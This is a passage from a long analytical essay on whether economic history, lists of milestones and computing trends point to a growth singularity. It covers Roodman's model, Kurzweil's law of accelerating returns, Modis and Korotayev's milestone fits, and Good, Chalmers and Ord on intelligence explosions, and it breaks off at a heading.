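Changing the ancient figures barely moves the predicted date of the explosion, but extending the series from 2000 to 2019 moves it from 2031 to 2047. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, which suggests that recent growth isn't following the curve.

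In the fits that start a million years ago, the economy has a 98% chance of never taking off, so human civilisation would be a fluke. Roodman says it may have been one, since only people in a world that took off are around to study it. He thinks it more likely that the equation leaves too much out, including how language changed the spread of ideas, and this is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BC.

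### Why Roodman does not forecast an explosion in 2047

Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation stops being accurate sometime before 2047. He names three things the equation ignores that would matter more as growth sped up.

In the equation, improvements happen in infinitely small steps and spread instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and any delay, however short, prevents output from becoming infinite. Output could still become enormous, though.

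The equation also fixes the shares of output that people consume and invest, though people would surely change those shares in an economy that doubled every few years. And it ignores the energy and natural resources that production uses up. Roodman ran a simulation with a stock of resources that sunlight slowly renews and economic activity depletes. Growth sped up about a thousand years earlier than it did without the resources, but then the resources ran down and output fell to zero.

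He concludes that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable, and that it might shoot up, collapse or do some of both. If the old pattern continues, he thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible cause.

### The evidence for jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim, which he traces to Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that the data are too weak to establish this smooth acceleration, and that a few separate accelerations are at least as plausible.

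The population data are weak evidence that growth sped up before 1500. McEvedy and Jones estimate 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. If population had grown at a constant rate from the first date to the last, it would have reached 231 million by the year 1. The only evidence of acceleration in these three figures is that the estimate for the year 1 is below 231 million. Roodman took the uncertainty in that estimate to be 75% either way, about twice what is needed to close the gap.

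In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reported fitting the growth rate of population to a power of its size, using data up to 1700. The estimated power ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and almost reaches Roodman's 0.55, so the test can't settle much. Garfinkel himself said that such poor data largely undermine it. Even the figures after 1500 are rough. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

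Garfinkel also argues that the economies before and after the Industrial Revolution worked so differently that one equation with fixed constants is unlikely to describe both. Before it, most people farmed, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, and almost all energy came from plants, animals, wind and water. Organised research hardly existed. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that wages in England were unusually high and coal unusually cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel became profitable there first.

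In the same discussion, Roodman replied that it matters little whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to size. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that it was roughly proportional in De Long's data. Any B above zero leads to an infinity, and his own estimate is 0.55, well below the value of 1 that proportionality implies. He also objected that critics seldom specify how far the data must stray from a curve to count against it.

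He agreed that the accelerations might be separate events, and his own results suggest this. When he fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, the actual GWP of 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the equation each time with all the earlier data. Three extreme values in a row are hard to attribute to chance. The economist Thomas Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, likewise found that productivity rises in a nearly straight line for long periods, and that the yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

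Separate accelerations don't rule out another one. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's jumps, if they continued, would also lead to something like a singularity. After a growth mode in which output doubles in weeks, the next might arrive within days and double output in seconds. But jumps are much harder to date, because two or three past ones give almost no indication of when the next will come, whereas the slope of a smooth curve can be measured today.

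### The steady growth of recent decades

Without its random term, Roodman's equation gives a growth rate in any year of 1/(B × the number of years left until the explosion). For 2019 that is 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, but actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Keeping B at 0.55 but starting from the actual growth rate, rather than the actual size of the economy, moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2069.

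Growth in the leading economies has been steadier still. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman accepts that GWP growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind the equation's predictions, but he thinks steady growth is harder to explain. In the standard model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan built in the 1950s, growth is steady because they assumed that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates set outside the model. If output can increase every input, including technology and people, the economy almost always either shrinks or accelerates.

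The argument depends on more output leading to more people, which has not happened since the demographic transition. Roodman's worked example shows how much this matters. In it, each unit of output spent on research produces new technology in proportion to A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ represents how hard new ideas become to find. If φ is −3, doubling the level of technology cuts what the same spending produces to an eighth. Growth in the example can explode as long as φ is above −9, and Roodman estimates that φ was about −3 in the United States from 1930 to 2015. On those numbers, the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't prevent an explosion.

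However, the example assumes that the workforce grows with output. If population doesn't depend on output, the same condition gives a threshold of about −1.6 instead of −9, and the American estimate of −3 is well below that. The economy would then grow only as fast as its population and other outside inputs allowed. Roodman estimates φ near zero for all of history, which is high enough for runaway growth in either case. But he derived his estimates from B by assuming that all inputs respond to output, so they can't be used to determine what happens when population does not.

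Productivity data also fit badly with acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity (the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields) rises by a roughly constant amount rather than a constant percentage. Professional forecasts followed the same pattern. Constant additions make the percentage rate fall over time. An index that starts at 100 and gains 1 point a year grows by 1% in the first year but only 0.5% once it reaches 200.

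### How automation could restart the acceleration

If machines could do people's work, the workforce would again grow with output, because some of the output would go into building more machines. Labour now limits growth because investment can't add workers. With technology and the number of workers fixed, doubling the world's buildings and equipment raises output by only about a quarter, if capital has a weight of one-third in production. If machines also supplied the labour, doubling this capital would double output.

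This alone would give faster growth but not accelerating growth. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, enough to build twice as many new machines, so the percentage growth rate would stay the same. Growth accelerates only if technology improves as well. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is then four times as large, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Output becomes 6 × 6, or 36, a ninefold rise after the first generation's fourfold rise.

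In his worked example, machines that replace workers would also move the threshold for φ back to about −9, which the American estimate of −3 would easily exceed. The loop would then run from output to machines to ideas, instead of from output to people to ideas. Machines can be built much faster than people can be raised and educated, so past growth is a poor guide to the speed of such an economy. The 2047 date does not predict when the machines will arrive, because the equation assumes that the loop is already running.

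### The last 5% of the work

The most common objection is that some work will remain hard to automate and will limit overall growth. Suppose production involves many tasks in fixed proportions, and machines take over 95% of the work, measured by the labour it needs. If machines do that part ten times as fast, production as a whole becomes only 6.9 times as fast, because the other 5% still takes as long as before. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the overall gain is 16.8 times. Even if the automated part takes no time at all, the limit is 20 times, reached when all workers have moved into the remaining 5% and twenty times as many people are doing it.

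The twentyfold limit applies to the size of the economy and does little to limit how fast it gets there. A twentyfold increase over ten years would mean growth of about 35% a year, which would count as explosive. Over thirty years it would mean 10.5% a year, still nearly three times the recent world average. The limit rises as the remaining share of work shrinks, reaching a hundredfold if only 1% is left. Explosive growth could therefore occur under this kind of bottleneck, but it could not continue indefinitely.

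Bottlenecks that more workers cannot relieve are more serious. A crop takes a season to grow, and a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Land and energy are also limited in a way that labour isn't. The effect on growth depends on how easily people can find substitutes for these or shift their spending to goods that need less of them.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed about a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they defined as growth ten times faster than is typical in today's leading economies, or something like 20% a year. They noted that many people who appeal to physical limits or scarce inputs never work out how much growth those limits would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but advised against much confidence in this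 number, partly because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of an approaching singularity, by which he meant a point after which improvements in computing and artificial intelligence would make economic growth rise sharply. In an earlier version (Nordhaus, 2017), he argued that whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs.

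Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace workers with computers as computers get cheaper. If it's 1.25, firms use about 1.25% more computers per worker when computers become 1% cheaper relative to workers, so computers' share of spending rises. If it's below 1, that share falls, and the economy still depends on people even though computers are cheap. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, a summary of the paper, describes a Nordhaus simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes, because the improving input makes up a growing part of the economy.

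The acceleration is slow at first. With that elasticity, the 10% improvement by itself raises the ratio of capital's income to wages by only about 2% a year, so the ratio takes some 35 years to double. With an elasticity of 0.8, the ratio would instead fall by about 2.5% a year, and the same innovation would never produce a singularity.

Nordhaus drew six predictions from his model and compared them with economic data. One was that productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an online forum, reports that productivity growth was slowing down. Jones and colleagues' finding of constant yearly gains also counts against this prediction. Another prediction was that the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%. That share is still far from 100%, since wages make up more than half of national income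 in most rich countries.

Hanson reports that the measured trend went in the opposite direction from four of the six predictions. According to the forum summary, Nordhaus's tests suggest that no singularity will come before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds, mainly because they asked how likely machines are to take over most work and what would follow, while Nordhaus asked whether existing trends lead to an explosion.

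Tests of this kind are much better at detecting an explosion that has begun than one that is a decade or two away. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every two years while everything else grows by 3% a year. At first it adds about 0.04 percentage points to growth, too little to detect. After seven years it makes up about 1% of the economy and adds 0.4 points, no more than an ordinary good year does. After about fifteen years it makes up 10% and adds four points a year, more than doubling the growth rate. Nordhaus's tests would have found nothing unusual for most of that time. But very few sectors have kept doubling that fast once they were a tenth of the economy, and by then the bottlenecks would start to matter.

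## Lists of milestones and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Figures for population and output cover only the human past. Some writers look for acceleration over a far longer span by listing major events since the origin of life, or of the universe, and measuring how the gaps between them shrink. Ray Kurzweil included charts of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* and explained them by a "law of accelerating returns". The charts are weak evidence of acceleration, because the way people choose events can produce this shape by itself. Kurzweil's data on the price of computing are much better evidence, but they show less acceleration than he expected.

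### How the milestone method works

A compiler lists events of roughly equal importance, such as the first cells with nuclei, the first stone tools, writing and the steam engine. The compiler then records how long ago each event happened and how many years passed before the next. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades, so both numbers are plotted on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs towards the present.

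Most later work uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined thirteen sets of milestones into 28, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Since he had kept only the most important events, he treated them all as equally important. The complexity each one adds therefore depends only on the dates, and is proportional to 1 divided by the time until the next milestone. The Industrial Revolution, 125 years before modern physics, gets 0.008, and the transistor, 45 years before the Internet, gets 0.022.

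Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and plotted the other 27 milestones. Meanwhile the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up his own list, which he presented in 2003 and published in 2005. It runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov plotted the number of events per year instead of the gap between events, which turns Kurzweil's falling line into a rising one.

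### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one formula to both lists, in which the rate of milestones per year is C/(t₀ − t). Von Foerster and his colleagues found the same simple hyperbola for population.

| | Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life, 4 billion years ago |
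| Last event | Internet and genome, 1995 | End of the communist bloc, 1991 |
| Fitted rate per year | 2.05/(2029 − t) | 1.89/(2027 − t) |
| Fit (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

The first formula gives a rate of about one milestone per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years around the time of Christ, and one per century around 1829. Both formulas become infinite at almost the same date as von Foerster's.

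Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve fits his data badly, with an R² of only 0.28 according to Korotayev (2025) in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Kurzweil had also printed a diagram of a mathematical singularity a few pages after his own chart without noticing that the two curves had the same shape. Korotayev doubted both lists at first, but the close agreement between the two formulas changed his mind. He still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events.

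### What even spacing produces

Someone compiling a list of milestones might pick ten events for each factor of ten in time before the present, because that seems a fair way to cover a long history.

| Years before the present | Length of period (years) | Events chosen | One event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 10 | 9 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 90 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 | 900 years |
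| 1 billion to 10 billion | 9 billion | 10 | 900 million years |

The number of events between x years ago and one year ago is ten times the base-10 logarithm of x, or 4.3 times its natural logarithm. The rate of events x years ago is the slope of this function, 4.3/x. On logarithmic scales the rate is a straight line, and it becomes infinite at x = 0, the date when the list was compiled. A scholar who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the events were.

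Modis and Panov did not follow such a rule deliberately, but their lists look much as if they had. Modis's list has about three events for each factor of ten, and Panov's has a little over two. Korotayev's method assigns each gap's rate to the event at its start. With perfectly even spacing at those densities, it would give constants of about 1.9 and 1.6, compared with the 2.05 and 1.89 he found. The constants depend mostly on how many events each man chose to include.

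The high R² is not impressive either, because each milestone on the list must be followed by another before the present. No gap can therefore be longer than the time between the milestone before it and the present, and this alone keeps the points near the line. If each new event fell at random between the previous one and the compiler's day, a list as long as Modis's would still give an R² of about 0.97. Real lists do better than random ones because compilers avoid picking events too close together. In a later study, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) spaced out his milestones explicitly. He sorted 128 milestones into time bins that widen geometrically into the past, then took the peaks as his 14 final milestones.

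The singularity dates that people have calculated from history also tend to fall near the time of calculation. Korotayev reports that the historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 by one method, though 2025 by another. Sergey Grinchenko calculated 1981 in a 2001 paper, and Panov calculated 2004 in 2003. Korotayev's own dates, from 2018, were 2027 and 2029.

Whether history appears to speed up or slow down also depends on the point from which time is measured. In physicists' lists of cosmic history, events cluster just after the Big Bang, and Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the development of the early universe as a separate, decelerating pattern. Some of that slowing is real, since the universe was cooling. But a list of events spaced evenly by factors of ten after the Big Bang will show deceleration, and one spaced that way before the present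 will show acceleration.

### Replies to the objection

Korotayev's main defence is that the two lists are independent. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources and Panov in Moscow mostly from Russian ones, and their original bibliographies shared no works. The lists also differ a great deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

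This shows that neither man copied the other, but it doesn't answer the objection. Two people can choose different events and still space them the same way, and if almost any list gives the same line, agreement between lists isn't surprising. The mismatch between the events counts against Korotayev, since two accounts of a real sequence of turning points should agree on what those points were. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's chart of fifteen lists from sources such as Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which all lie along one band.

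A better reply uses evidence from outside the lists. Korotayev (2020), in a presentation also titled *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of milestones in the human period. The two should rise together under Kremer's theory that more people have more ideas. Alexey Fomin calculated that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. Any two series that rise this steeply correlate strongly, so the 0.997 is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, population estimates do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones, and they support the claim that change really did accelerate over roughly the last ten thousand years. The lists have no such support for the billions of years before that.

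Counting many small events by a fixed rule would be a fairer test of Kurzweil's law, but it gives the law no clear support. Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, counted more than 7,000 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the yearly number by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. The count depends on what one book's editors chose to include, and dividing by population measures how inventive each person is, not how fast the world changes. But his result shows how easily a different selection rule can reverse the trend.

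Some of the dates the formula predicts have also passed. If Modis's list had continued at its average spacing towards 2029, new milestones would have come in about 2013, 2021 and 2025. Modis counts only one milestone since 1995, the emergence of artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023.

### Modis's peak and Korotayev's inflection

Modis never thought that his list pointed to a singularity. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares two curves fitted to the 28 milestones. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis saw none of them. The other, a bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic quantity, put the peak of complexity at the Internet and the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

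Modis's theoretical argument is an analogy with physics. When cream sits on top of coffee, the cup is easy to describe. Halfway through mixing, swirls of cream make it hard to describe, and once the two have mixed completely, the cup is easy to describe again. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. He defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve.

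However, a cup of coffee left alone settles into equilibrium, while the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun, and Modis calls the world of his milestones an open system. He also accepts that his link between entropy and complexity doesn't hold in general. The fits don't make up for this weakness, because the exponential and logistic curves describe the 28 milestones about equally well except for the last point. The choice between them therefore rests on one gap of 45 years and on what his 2002 abstract calls "common sense".

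Modis revised his curve after the arrival of AI. The old curve put the next milestone 38 years after the Internet, but he dates AI to only 28 years after it, so the pace was still rising. His new curve, fitted to human milestones only, again peaks at about the present. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, reports an R² of 0.98 for it and puts the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing. He expects it to add less complexity than AI. He calls the method an approximate heuristic, and one of his four main sources is a list from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. A change as large as the Internet before the 2040s would contradict his forecast.

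Korotayev accepts the hyperbola but thinks it is about to end, or has already ended. Population left its curve long before the predicted date, and he expects technology to do the same. He therefore reads 2027–2029 as an inflection, after which change continues but stops accelerating. David LePoire, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, reaches a similar view from a logistic model of discovery, like the one in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, in which only half the discoveries have been made at the midpoint. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire note that contributors to their book on the subject disagree about whether the trend leads to a singularity, levels off, or exists at all.

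Korotayev has since argued nearly the reverse with two colleagues. The abstract of Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev's *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* puts the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2027–2029 "close to one", because those dates coincide with the evolutionary singularity. In 2018 he had warned against taking such coincidences too seriously. That was the better judgement, since a date that comes largely from the spacing of milestones on a list does not show when engineers will build artificial general intelligence.

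### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory does not depend on the milestone charts. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. Each technology improves along an S-curve. As its progress slows, the incentive to replace it grows, and a new technology begins its own S-curve at a higher level. He counted five such stages in computing since 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

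His mathematics is short. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and let the computing power that a dollar buys be proportional to W. If people learn at a rate proportional to computing power, W grows exponentially. If the learning also depends on N, the amount people spend on computing, then

dW/dt = kNW

where k is a constant. The percentage growth rate of W is kN, so it rises whenever spending rises. With exponential growth in N the result is a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking but which never becomes infinite.

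Kurzweil's argument depends on the assumption that each addition to knowledge improves computers as much as the last one did. A succession of S-curves does not guarantee this. If a new technology with a limit 100 times higher arrives every twenty years, computing power doubles about every three years. If each new limit is higher only by a fixed amount, computing power grows linearly. The past record can show which case has held so far, but the law gives no reason why the next technology must be a hundred times better.

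Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second a fixed sum bought on machines since the 1890 census. He found a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) includes the observation that each dot on such charts is a company or project with its own troubles, yet together the dots make a smooth curve. In 2024 Kurzweil put the total gain since 1939 at about 75 quadrillion times, which is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every year and a half. This is a remarkably long run of exponential growth, though the average doesn't show whether the doublings are still getting faster.

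### Kurzweil's dates and his forecasting record

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* set the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were accurate. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He later graded 147 predictions that he had made in 1999 for 2009, and judged 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong scored his 2009 predictions much lower, and rated more than half of his predictions for 2019 as false. He had predicted that by 2009 people would create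 most text by speaking to a computer, and that by 2019 displays in glasses and contact lenses would be in everyday use.

Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power are easier to check because he gave numbers. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. In 2023, Nvidia's leading consumer graphics card cost $1,600 and performed about 83 trillion standard-precision calculations per second. That is 52 trillion per $1,000, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 400. Even the last point on his 2024 chart, a data-centre chip that performs about half a trillion calculations per second for each dollar, falls short of the forecast by a factor of 40.

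This doesn't refute the 2029 date. Kurzweil tied intelligence to computing power, but language models became capable when a dollar bought less of it than he had assumed. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would pass a strict Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. Kapor looked likely to win for most of the next twenty years, but he no longer does. Kurzweil seems better at predicting that something will happen than when people will adopt it, and some of his correct predictions seem to have come true in a different way than he described.

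### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's law in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They observed that it summarises past trends, which can end, and is not a law of physics. They argued that human-level machines need suitable software as well as faster hardware, and that people would have to understand human thought in detail before they could write that software. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow this work. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so their understanding advances more slowly. Allen and Greaves thought a singularity possible one day but not by 2045.

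Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as his critics feared. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which shrink to about 50 million once repetition is removed, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must build its trillions of connections by repeating a modest number of patterns. But a short set of instructions can still be hard to understand. The genome works only inside a developing body, and biologists have had the full sequence for two decades without being able to work out the brain's structure from it.

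Events since 2011 have gone against Allen and Greaves on software. Without a theory of human thought, engineers trained large neural networks on text, and the networks acquired broad abilities that nobody had programmed and few people can explain. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but AI developers made progress without first understanding the brain. The brake could still apply to the next improvements in AI, since its logic is not specific to brains.

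### Computing trends up to 2026

The stages Kurzweil described are visible in recent hardware. John Hennessy and David Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019) reports that ordinary processors' speed grew about 52% a year from the mid-1980s to 2003, but only about 3% a year by 2018. As that S-curve flattened, graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, took over the most demanding computations.

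The new curve is no steeper than the old one, however. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which halves them in about two years. Both rates are slower than the one-year doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001. Progress has remained exponential, but it has not accelerated as he expected. Costs can also rise for a while. In January 2026 the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory chips would jump by more than half in one quarter, as data centres bought up supply.

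The trend looks quite different when measured by what computers accomplish. The *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Cheaper chips explain only about a factor of two. Better software, smaller models and competition account for the rest.

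Higher spending has driven much of the growth in the computing used to train leading AI models, as the N in Kurzweil's equation would suggest. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this computing had grown four to five times a year, and the cost of training about 2.4 times a year. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million would cost more than $600 billion ten years later. Long before then, either the price of computing would have to fall much faster or the growth in training compute would have to slow.

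## Machines that improve machines

Higher spending explains much of the recent growth in computing for AI, and spending cannot keep multiplying. In Good's intelligence explosion, progress would instead speed up because machines would take over designing machines, each a better designer than the last. Whether this leads to a runaway depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists have recently begun to estimate this rate from data on AI companies.

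### Good's argument step by step

Good believed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers supplied a step that Good left out. If people design the first such machine, it can design a machine better than itself, because it can design a better machine than any that people can design.

That guarantees one improvement. For the process to continue, each successor must be better at design in particular, and the improvements must not shrink too fast. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its maker but can build only a 5% improvement, which can build only a 2.5% improvement, and so on. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good's premises are consistent with this outcome, so his "unquestionably" was too strong.

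Good also thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could build the first machine, so he included a theory of how groups of nerve cells represent meaning. The success of large neural networks suggests that he was wrong about needing this understanding first, but the explosion argument doesn't depend on how the first machine is built. It also doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could run through many AI systems, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next.

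### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divided the argument into three premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He claimed that there will be AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. All three claims assume that no "defeater", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

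He argued that there will be AI because the brain is a machine, which people could in principle simulate in detail. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

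The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but that method has no obvious room for improvement. Copying a brain into a computer has the same weakness, since a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent. Engineers can improve a learning program, however, by refining its learning method or training it for longer. Today's leading systems are learning programs, which supports Chalmers's step.

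The last step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase, so the thesis has to hold for only about fifty generations. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

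He also showed that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also needs a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode while most other abilities barely change.

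His direct evidence for proportionality is thin. He observed that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it gives no reason to expect high returns after many rounds of improvement. He also notes that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right. The proportionality thesis is a claim about rates, so the evidence for it has to come from measuring how research responds to more and better researchers.

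### The equation for research that feeds on itself

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For AI it takes the form

dA/dt = cL^a A^b

where A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because twice as many people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b is the φ of Roodman's example, which represents how hard new ideas become to find. If b is 1, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year, and if b is below 1, the team's percentage gains shrink.

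As long as people do the research, L grows only when companies hire. When AI does the research, L depends on A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual way of modelling this. A stands for efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing can do. With a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

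dA/dt = kA^(a + b)

where k is a new constant that includes the number of chips. If a + b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1 it is hyperbolic, and below 1 the percentage growth rate falls over time. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − a − b) times as long as the one before. When a + b is 1.2, that factor is 0.87, and when it is 0.8 the factor is 1.15. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

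| Doublings | Improvement | Months needed, a + b = 1.2 | Months needed, a + b = 1 | Months needed, a + b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4× | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 5 | 32× | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | 87 | 240 | 1,211 |
| Unlimited | – | 93 | never | never |

In the 1.2 case, all the doublings together take about 93 months, so the formula reaches infinity in less than eight years. In the 0.8 case, the twentieth doubling alone takes almost fourteen years. But the two cases are only a few months apart after two doublings, so the early record of a runaway process would look much like that of one that was slowing down.

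Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Suppose automation suddenly gives a company the equivalent of thirty times as many researchers, and a is 0.5. Progress immediately becomes about 5.5 times as fast. If a + b is 0.8, growth slows from then on, but the software still improves a thousandfold in about 44 months, compared with ten years at the old pace of one doubling a year. Much of the practical concern about automated research therefore doesn't depend on whether a + b is above 1.

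Ord notes that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, which he calls an "efficiency explosion". He treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but the equation does not model what Good described.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The time A takes to grow by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed of growth at that level, and the formula has a finite-time singularity only if the times for all the steps add up to a finite number. The total is finite for dA/dt = A^1.2 but infinite for dA/dt = A log A, although growth under the second formula still overtakes every exponential. Growth of this kind would occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number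 of AI researchers. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, and that even a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would rule it out.

A more important limit is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helps to build, which Ord calls the generation time. Like the delays that Roodman's equation leaves out, any minimum generation time keeps the curve from becoming vertical. In the 1.2 case, the twentieth doubling takes 26 days and the thirtieth less than a week, while training a leading model has usually taken weeks or months. The equation would stop describing what happens somewhere around that point. The software would by then be about a million times more efficient, so the limit would matter much less for people living at the time than for the mathematics.

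### Thorstad's case against a runaway

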